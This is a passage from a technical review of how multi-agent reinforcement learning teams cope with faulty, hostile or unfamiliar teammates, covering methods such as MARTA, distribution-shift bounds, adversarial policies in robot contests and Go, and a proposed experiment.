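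Ordinary MAPPO teams also failed in a way that suggests missing practice. On 4m_vs_3m, once one of the four marines turned hostile, the remaining three did not concentrate their fire or step back from approaching enemies to make them give chase. Both are basic StarCraft skills, but a team that normally has one more marine than the enemy probably has little need for them.

Li and colleagues also trained a version with the same kind of hostile teammates but no belief network, and it still made mistakes. Its marines sometimes retreated correctly but split their fire between two enemies. In one battle, the hostile marine moved forward, and two wounded teammates retreated as if help were coming. That left a third, weaker marine exposed, and the enemy killed it at once.

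The difference may come from memory rather than from the belief network's inference. The listed settings give the policy a feed-forward network and the belief network a recurrent one, so the version without beliefs may also have had no memory. Training a recurrent policy with the same hostile partners but no explicit beliefs would separate the two explanations.

### Choosing when a member fails

MARTA, a method by Mguni and colleagues, tests which rare situations need practice. At every training step, a learning component called the Switcher decides whether an agent should malfunction and, if so, which one. The faulty agent acts at random or follows a learned harmful policy. The Switcher is rewarded when the team's return falls but penalized for every fault. In Traffic Junction, where agents must cross a road network without colliding, it triggered most faults at intersections and at the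 entrances and exits of roads.

In a game where a team must catch a fleeing agent, Mguni and colleagues compared the Switcher with a version that triggered faults at random moments. Training with the Switcher's chosen faults worked much better. This supports a more precise form of the practice explanation, in which agents need experience of situations where a teammate's failure matters, not only of erratic teammates in general.

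The method leaves the networks of QMIX and VDN unchanged. With QMIX as the base, it raised the final return under faults by 11.1% in Traffic Junction and 21.4% in the pursuit game. On SMACv2, a redesigned version of SMAC with more varied battles, the gain was 114.9% with three marines and 9.3% with eight. One faulty marine disrupts a squad of three much more than a squad of eight, so training has more room to help, although a low starting score also makes a relative gain look large. Agents with monotonic team values can learn better responses to a faulty partner if they train with one.

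MARTA's gains do not fully rule out value decomposition as a cause of brittleness, because MARTA may change the learning target as well as the training episodes. In the simplified version for which Mguni and colleagues prove convergence, the learning target is the smaller of the ordinary target and the value if a fault starts now. This removes part of the assumption that every teammate will act well from the next step on. The gains could come from the new episodes, the more cautious target or both.

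The gains are also measured in play under faults, at the checkpoint with the best average return, so a team that had simply become better at the game would show a gain too. Zhao and colleagues' crash training on 3s_vs_5z had already shown how much of an apparent gain in robustness can come from general skill.

### How far the robustness carries over

Agents that have learned a general ability to work around a bad teammate should also handle deviations they never practised. Li and colleagues tested their teams with agents that acted at random, with noise in one agent's observations, and with attackers that had trained against other algorithms. Averaged over these conditions, the belief-based team earned 25.45% more than the other methods on StarCraft, 5.88% more on Level-Based Foraging and 5.81% more in the matching game.

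Agents trained with RMAAC, a method that corrupts their observations, withstood that kind of noise but failed when a teammate's actions changed. The belief-based team, trained only with changed actions, also coped with corrupted observations. Li and colleagues explain that corrupted observations harm a team by making an agent act badly, which its teammates see as another case of strange actions.

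Robustness carried over less well when the malfunction could move between agents. Li and colleagues assume that at most one agent is hostile and that it stays the same for the whole episode. When Mguni and colleagues let only a single fixed agent malfunction, in both training and testing, MARTA and Li and colleagues' method did about equally well. When any agent could malfunction at any step of the test, MARTA did better in all four environments. This is probably because a belief network trained on episodes with one unchanging hostile agent learns to settle on one culprit, which doesn't help when a different agent starts to malfunction.

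The 2025 study by Li's group suggested that preparing for small disturbances from every teammate also gave poor protection against a single large, lasting one. M3DDPG trains each agent as if all the others' actions had shifted slightly in the most harmful direction. In the study's StarCraft replays, marines trained with M3DDPG followed a hostile teammate away from the battle, just as those trained with MADDPG did.

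In the SMAX study, M3PPO, a PPO version of the same idea, won 40.1% of battles against familiar opponents and 15.3% against unfamiliar ones, while plain MAPPO won 61.0% and 34.5%. Training agents to expect slightly worse actions everywhere made them weaker without making them more adaptable.

Training with faulty or hostile members also does little to solve the problem of conventions. Suppose an agent has learned that every teammate is either a normal partner or a saboteur, and it plays ten rounds of the three-action game with a capable partner who uses the other convention. It loses 2 points in the first mismatch, takes the partner for a saboteur, and plays the safe action for the other nine rounds, for a total of 7. An agent that copied the partner instead would earn 16. Li and colleagues make the same distinction between their hostile members and the partners in ad hoc coordination, who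 are unfamiliar but share the team's goals. They tested random, hostile and misinformed members, but not a competent teammate with different habits.

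## Whether this is ordinary distribution shift

Machine learning systems of all kinds tend to do worse when conditions differ from those in training. Researchers call this difference a *distribution shift* and already have remedies for it, such as training under more varied conditions. If a deviating teammate is just another changed condition, the team's brittleness needs no separate theory, and the usual remedies should work.

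### Kinds of distribution shift

Under *covariate shift*, the agent meets different inputs, but the right response to each input stays the same, as when a robot that learned to sort parcels by day starts working at night. Under *changed dynamics*, the same action in the same state has different consequences, as when a walking robot moves from carpet to ice, so the right response can change even if the input looks identical.

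A policy can also cause a shift by its own actions. Suppose a learner copies an expert and gets almost every decision right. One mistake can take it into a situation the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow, so it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell worked out the cost in 2010. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states their result, a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each state loses at most on the order of

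$$\min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$$

over an episode of $H$ steps, if each step is worth at most 1 point. The square appears because a mistake can spoil every step that remains. With 100 steps and one error per thousand decisions, a learner that recovers from each mistake at once loses about 0.1 points, but the bound allows a loss of about 10. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that a learner can avoid this growth if it knows the transition probabilities. A changed teammate makes exactly that knowledge out of date.

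### A changed teammate as a changed environment

For any one agent, the teammates are part of the environment. Suppose for simplicity that everyone observes the true state. When agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, the next state also depends on what the others do, so agent $i$ faces the environment's transition probabilities averaged over its teammates' policies:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

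The task fixes $P$, but $P_i$ changes whenever a teammate's policy does. Agent $i$'s reward is also averaged over its teammates' actions, so it can change too. An agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy and the environment stay the same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out.

In the gate game, a runner who waits at a shut gate finds it open on the next attempt with probability 0.99 if the gatekeeper slips once in a hundred attempts, and with probability 0 if the gatekeeper has broken down. A jammed gate would also stay shut, and a runner who sees only the gate could not distinguish this from a broken-down gatekeeper and would have no reason to treat the two differently.

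The size of the change depends on how much the teammate matters. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) calls this the teammate's *influence*, measured by how far the teammate's policy can change the transition probabilities. If the influence is zero, the transitions stay fixed and only the rewards can change.

When agents observe only part of the state, a changed teammate also changes what the same observation means. A Hanabi hint that reliably marked a playable card no longer does so if the partner now gives hints at random. The input is familiar, but the agent's old response to it is wrong, so this is not covariate shift.

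Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022) studied teams that are still learning in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*. They divide the change in an agent's local transitions into an exogenous part, caused by the other agents' policies, and an endogenous part, caused by its own. When one member of a trained team deviates and the others keep their policies, the change in the others' local transitions is at first entirely exogenous. The others then react to the deviator, reach unfamiliar situations and act badly there, so the changed dynamics lead to covariate shift and the kind of compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell described.

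### How much return a shift can cost

*Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) bounds how much the expected return can change when a teammate is replaced. It calls two teammate policies $\epsilon$-similar if swapping one for the other changes the probability of any episode by at most a fraction $\epsilon$. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the swap then changes the expected return by at most the same fraction. The condition is hard to meet because small differences in action probabilities multiply over an episode. If each action in a 100-step episode becomes 1% more likely, the episode can become 2.7 times as likely. A teammate that does something its predecessor never did fails the condition however large $\epsilon$ is.

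A bound based on single decisions is easier to apply. The *total variation distance* between two policies in a given situation is the smallest share of the time that they must choose differently, however closely their random choices are matched. Let $\delta$ be the largest such distance between the deviator $d$ and the member it replaced, over all situations. Let $\Lambda$ be the most that this member's choice of one action can change the team's expected return, if everyone follows the trained policies afterwards. Sun and colleagues start from a standard identity that expresses the return of a new policy through the old policy's advantages. Applied to a team with one changed member, it gives

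$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{-i}, d) \le \frac{\Lambda\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At each step, the deviator costs the team at most $\Lambda\delta$ compared with the original member, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the steps.

In the one-step, three-action game with payoffs of 2, −2 and 1, $\Lambda$ is 4 and the bound is $4\delta$. The bound is tight, because a partner that moves a share $\delta$ of its play from action 1 to action 2 lowers the team's expected return by exactly $4\delta$. In a StarCraft battle with returns between 0 and 20 and a discount of 0.99, the bound is $2000\delta$, which exceeds the maximum return once $\delta$ passes 0.01. It therefore can't rule out a total loss of return even when a marine changes its behaviour on only one step in a hundred.

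The bound also covers the whole loss, avoidable and unavoidable, and applies equally to faulty, unfamiliar and adversarial teammates. It limits the loss from a shift of a given size, but two shifts of the same size can cause very different losses.

### Several deviators at once

Jin and Montana prove in *Partial Action Replacement* that, with several deviators, the shift need not grow as fast as the number of joint actions. They study *offline learning*, in which agents learn only from a fixed record of past episodes. Their result assumes that the recorded policy is *factorised*, meaning that each agent chose its action independently of the others, given the state.

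Let $\mu_i$ be the policy agent $i$ followed in the record, and suppose that a set $S$ of the agents switch to new policies $\pi_i$. Write $D_S$ for the distribution of the situations that the team then visits, and $D_0$ for the recorded one. Jin and Montana prove that

$$\mathrm{TV}(D_S, D_0) \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{TV}(\pi_i, \mu_i),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance. Four agents with ten actions each have 10,000 joint actions, yet if all four switch, the bound is only four times as large as for one agent that moves equally far. If the recorded agents coordinated their choices, the bound grows by one extra term for the strength of the correlation, which does not depend on the number of agents.

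A "deviating" agent here is one that has learned something better than the recorded behavior, so the result does not directly concern faults or sabotage. But the mathematics is the same for any change of policy, and trained CTDE agents do choose independently given their histories. The bound on the shift in where the team ends up grows linearly, but the loss of return need not. In the three-action game, the team loses 4 if one agent switches from action 1 to action 2, but nothing if both switch, even though the shift is larger.

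### The case that nothing more is involved

If a deviator's policy is fixed, finding a good response to it is an ordinary single-agent problem with unfamiliar dynamics. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) treats changes in the other agents alongside changes in the environment, bounding the difference in an agent's return by how much its own policy, the other agents' policies and the environment's dynamics have each changed. The main explanation for brittleness, too little practice in rare situations, doesn't depend on teammates either, since it also applied to Kakade and Langford's single agent.

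*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical result that fits this view. In its setting, a mediator recommends actions to several self-interested agents, as a navigation app does to drivers, and learns by imitating an expert mediator. The paper constructs a game in which the learner matches the expert perfectly in every situation that arises while everyone obeys. Yet one agent can gain more by disobeying the learner than by disobeying the expert, and the difference is proportional to the length of the game. Disobedience leads to a state that never appears in the expert's records, so the learner cannot infer from them what to recommend there, even with infinitely many records.

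The remedies are the usual ones for missing data. Tang and colleagues prove that the problem becomes manageable if the records cover every state, or if the learner can ask the expert about new states. The gap then grows only in proportion to the episode's length, which matches the best known guarantees for a single agent. On this view, a brittle team has a policy that was not trained on some states, and a teammate's deviation happens to lead it into them.

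### Partners optimised to do harm

Unlike a worn motor, an attacker can search for the team's weakest point. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) measured how much this search matters in *Adversarial Policies*, using two-player contests between simulated robots. The target robots had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers then froze each target robot's policy and trained an opponent against it for 20 million steps.

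In one game, a runner must get past a blocker to a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of episodes against the same adversary, so nearly all of the extra losses were avoidable. Hiding the position did not make the runner better in general, since it then lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time.

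Gleave and colleagues then tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would have the same effect. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game and in sumo wrestling, although they won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout. Yet a random opponent pushed the runner's internal activations almost as far from their usual pattern as the adversary did, so by that measure two shifts of similar size had very different results.

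The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a motionless opponent is also easy to beat, and a runner could respond to it clumsily and still reach the line. In a team the bias is reversed, because a useless partner leaves the team a member short. When Lin and colleagues took over a Stalker, random actions alone made the team lose nearly every battle, so the optimised policy could do little further damage.

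Training Gleave's robots against a particular adversary cut its win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a newly trained adversary won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner. Later work found the same pattern in Go, where the players under attack are far stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts learned to use the same strategy.

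Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training, after which the original adversary never won. The adversary's win rate rose back to 92% after further training that took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a version that still lost 81% of its games to a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computing power. A different type of neural network was vulnerable too. Most of these attacks were variants of one idea involving a group of stones connected in a ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent identical to the program gives it little reason to explore.

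All of these are contests, so they don't directly measure the size of the effect in teams. They do show that an optimiser can find large avoidable losses in a policy that plays well on average, and even in one that has practised against known attacks. The difference from ordinary shift is one of degree, because an optimised deviator with a fixed policy still induces one set of transition probabilities, and theories of robust single-agent control already cover the worst dynamics within a given range. The difference also applies only to adversaries, although an engineer who must guarantee good play under every possible fault would face the same search for the worst case.

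### Partners that react

A deviating teammate poses a harder problem than changed lighting, but one of the same kind, even though the teammate responds to what the others do and lighting does not. Ice also responds to how a robot walks on it, and the transition probabilities $P_i$ already depend on agent $i$'s action. If the deviator follows a fixed policy, its reactions are part of those probabilities. If it has memory, the contents of that memory are one more hidden part of the state.

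A deviator that keeps learning is a different kind of problem, because its behaviour depends on the policy its teammates adopt, so no fixed set of transition probabilities describes it. In the ten-round version of the three-action game, copying the partner's last action worked well with a partner who always plays action 2. An attacker that has learned the copying rule switches action every round, so the teammate is always one round behind, and the team ends with −20, although playing safe would have earned 10. The best response to one shift is therefore the worst response to the next, and the attacker changes its behaviour only because the team changed its policy. The repeated searches against Go programs follow the same pattern, except that the attacker learned between games instead of during them.

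Faults do not pursue a team in this way, but they can still set off a chain of bad responses, since one teammate's mistake is a new deviation for all the others. Suppose that after a fifth teammate fails, each of the four healthy ones makes a serious mistake with probability 0.01 per step. Over 50 steps, a single agent would have a 39% chance of making at least one such mistake, but the group of four would have an 87% chance. This is the compounding that Ross and Bagnell described, and it happens faster with more agents, so for faults the difference from ordinary distribution shift is again one of degree.

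### Conventions that no amount of data reveals

Collecting more data from the training task usually reduces the harm from covariate shift, because it covers more inputs. But an agent can't learn from that data which of several equally good conventions a new partner will use. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* illustrates this problem using games in which two agents each choose a number and know the reward rule perfectly. In one game, the reward is the product of the two numbers, so the agents do well if both numbers are positive or both are negative.

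Suppose two agents each choose a number, and each learns its best response to the other's recorded choices. If the first agent's recorded numbers average −0.02 and the second's average 0.04, the first learns to choose ever larger positive numbers and the second learns to choose negative ones. Each responds correctly to the data, but their rewards keep falling. A second game has two equally good solutions, where both agents choose about 0.61 or both choose about −0.61. If the recorded actions average zero, the agents always end at zero instead of at either solution, however large the dataset is.

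The learning method causes part of the problem, since agents that planned together could pick one solution and keep to it. But planning doesn't help an agent paired with a stranger. Even with perfect knowledge of the game, the agent would know only that both solutions are good, not which one the stranger's training run happened to produce. Some four-player Hanabi teams have near-zero cross-play scores for the same reason. The remedies from imitation learning wouldn't be enough either, because an expert asked about unvisited states can report only its own convention.

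A change in a teammate's behaviour differs in kind from covariate shift, because no single response is right with every partner. It is less clearly different from a change in dynamics. A robot cannot work out from practice on carpet whether the next floor will be ice. In both cases, the agent has to practise with a range of possibilities and then identify the one it has met. Conventions differ from dynamics in that even a complete description of the task does not determine which convention a partner will follow.

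The problem concerns competent partners that follow different conventions, rather than faults or adversaries as such. A partner that acts at random has no convention for its teammates to identify. An attacker can imitate a convention, but the difficulty then comes from its aims.

### Traces that teammates could use

Teammates could adapt to a changed partner by using the evidence in its behaviour. Lin and colleagues suggested a defence of this kind, in which every agent estimates the other agents' values for their actions and uses the estimates to identify a malicious member. Adapting can be quick when the evidence is clear. Suppose one gatekeeper in a thousand has broken down for good, and a working one fails on 1% of attempts. The probability of a breakdown is about 9% after one failure, about 91% after two in a row and 99.9% after three.

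A robot can also detect physical changes, for example by noticing that its feet are slipping. The difference is one of degree, and a team often has the advantage because agents can observe a visible partner's habits before those habits cause harm. The agents in Tessera and colleagues' Prediction Game learned to do this once training required it. An agent can learn much less about a frozen partner that is out of sight.

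Traces are most useful when the partner has no reason to hide anything, as when it is faulty or an honest stranger. An attacker can behave normally until the decisive moment, or it can exploit the team's attention, as the contorted blocker did to a runner that would have won if it hadn't looked at the blocker. Gleave and colleagues note that extra information could never hurt an ideal reasoner, so the harm came from how the runner's network used what it observed.

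### When hedging against a partner backfires

A standard remedy for an uncertain environment is to give up some average return to avoid bad outcomes. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, preprint, April 2026) argues that this caution can destabilise cooperation. Its example is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each gets 5 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −5, and anyone who hunts the hare gets 2 whatever the partner does.

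If the partner hunts the stag with probability $q$, the stag pays $10q - 5$ on average, so it beats the hare when $q$ is above 0.7. A cautious hunter subtracts a penalty in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoff, which is $10\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ for the stag and zero for the hare. The penalty therefore falls only on the cooperative choice. With a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations, the partner has to be 78% reliable before the stag is worth hunting. (The paper's formula for the increase divides by the payoff spread of 10, which its own derivation does not support, but the direction is right.)

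Ganguly and colleagues tested five attitudes to risk over 200 rounds. When the partner's behaviour was 40% noise, the cautious learners ended up hunting the stag only about half the time, while the neutral and risk-seeking learners stayed above 90%. If "40% noise" means that a cooperative partner acts at random on 40% of rounds, the partner still hunts the stag 80% of the time. Hunting the stag then has an average payoff of 3, compared with 2 for the hare, so the cautious learners lowered their average payoff by hunting the stag less often.

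The effect could be worse when both hunters are learning, because each one's retreat to the hare makes hunting stag less rewarding for the other. Caution about a partner can therefore make the partner less reliable, whereas caution about the weather has no effect on the weather. So when partners learn, a shift in a partner's behavior differs in kind from a shift in the weather. In a trained team whose members no longer learn, hedging lowers the return somewhat but can't start this cycle of growing caution.

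The evidence comes from only one two-player game, and the paper uses the sign of its risk parameter inconsistently, so it is hard to be sure which learner produced which result. Unlike teammates with a shared reward, the hunters have separate payoffs. If they shared the total, the stag would be worth hunting once the partner was 35% reliable, and the same penalty would raise that threshold only to 38%. Robust training also helped some StarCraft teams when it prepared them for small amounts of uncertainty.

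Ganguly and colleagues propose putting the caution in the learning process instead of the payoff. Their agent keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often its partner cooperates, and scales down what it learns from hunting the stag by the factor $1/(1 + \beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p))$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. An erratic partner makes $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ large, so the agent learns less from each hunt and doesn't abandon cooperation over a few bad rounds. A partner that has stopped cooperating for good becomes predictable, and the agent then learns from it at full speed.

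### An experiment to separate the views

No existing study compares different kinds of deviating teammate at the same size of shift and measures the avoidable loss. Such an experiment could start with teams trained in the ordinary way on tasks with a spare team member, such as the StarCraft map 4m_vs_3m, and on tasks with rival conventions, such as Hanabi. The experimenter would then replace one member with a partner that acts at random, a competent partner from another training run, or a partner optimised to lower the team's return.

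To equalise the shifts, the experimenter would use total variation distance to measure how much each replacement's choices differ from the original member's over an episode, and compare partners at matched values such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The random partner can reach each value by acting normally part of the time. The attacker has to train under the same limit, or it would not be the worst partner at that distance. For the unfamiliar partner, the experimenter would do better to pick runs that are already at the right distance, because a partner that switched between two conventions from step to step would follow neither.

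The experimenter would estimate the best achievable return $B(d)$ by freezing each replacement, retraining the other members beside it several times and taking the best result. Another team should train with all the replacements without being told which one it has, because this is a fairer standard for teammates that must find that out. The original team should also get the same amount of extra training with its normal partner, to measure how much of any gain comes from extra training alone.

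In the three-action game, an illustrative case small enough to solve by hand, the optimised partner moves some of its play from action 1 to action 2. A partner with the other convention would do the same.

| Distance from the trained policy | Total loss, random partner | Avoidable loss, random partner | Total loss, optimised partner | Avoidable loss, optimised partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
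| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Teammate deviations of equal size can cause different losses even in a single step, where no partner can react. A higher avoidable loss with the optimised partner would not show that this is more than ordinary distribution shift, because a single agent would also lose more from the worst change in dynamics than from a random one of the same size.

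A more telling comparison would be to train teams with random deviators only and then test them with the other two kinds. If brittleness is just a gap in the data, this training should recover much of the avoidable loss with every kind of partner at the same distance. If conventions and optimisation also contribute, the gains should be limited to random partners. Li and colleagues (2025) found weak transfer between kinds of disturbance, which suggests that the gains might not carry over far.

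The other comparison is between a live attacker and a replay of an attacker's recorded actions from earlier episodes. The replay departs from normal play as much as the live attacker does but can't react to the team. If the two cause about the same avoidable loss, reactions matter little, which supports the view that this is ordinary distribution shift. The live attacker should do more damage if the harm depends on reacting to the team, and the gap should widen if it can keep learning while the team adapts.
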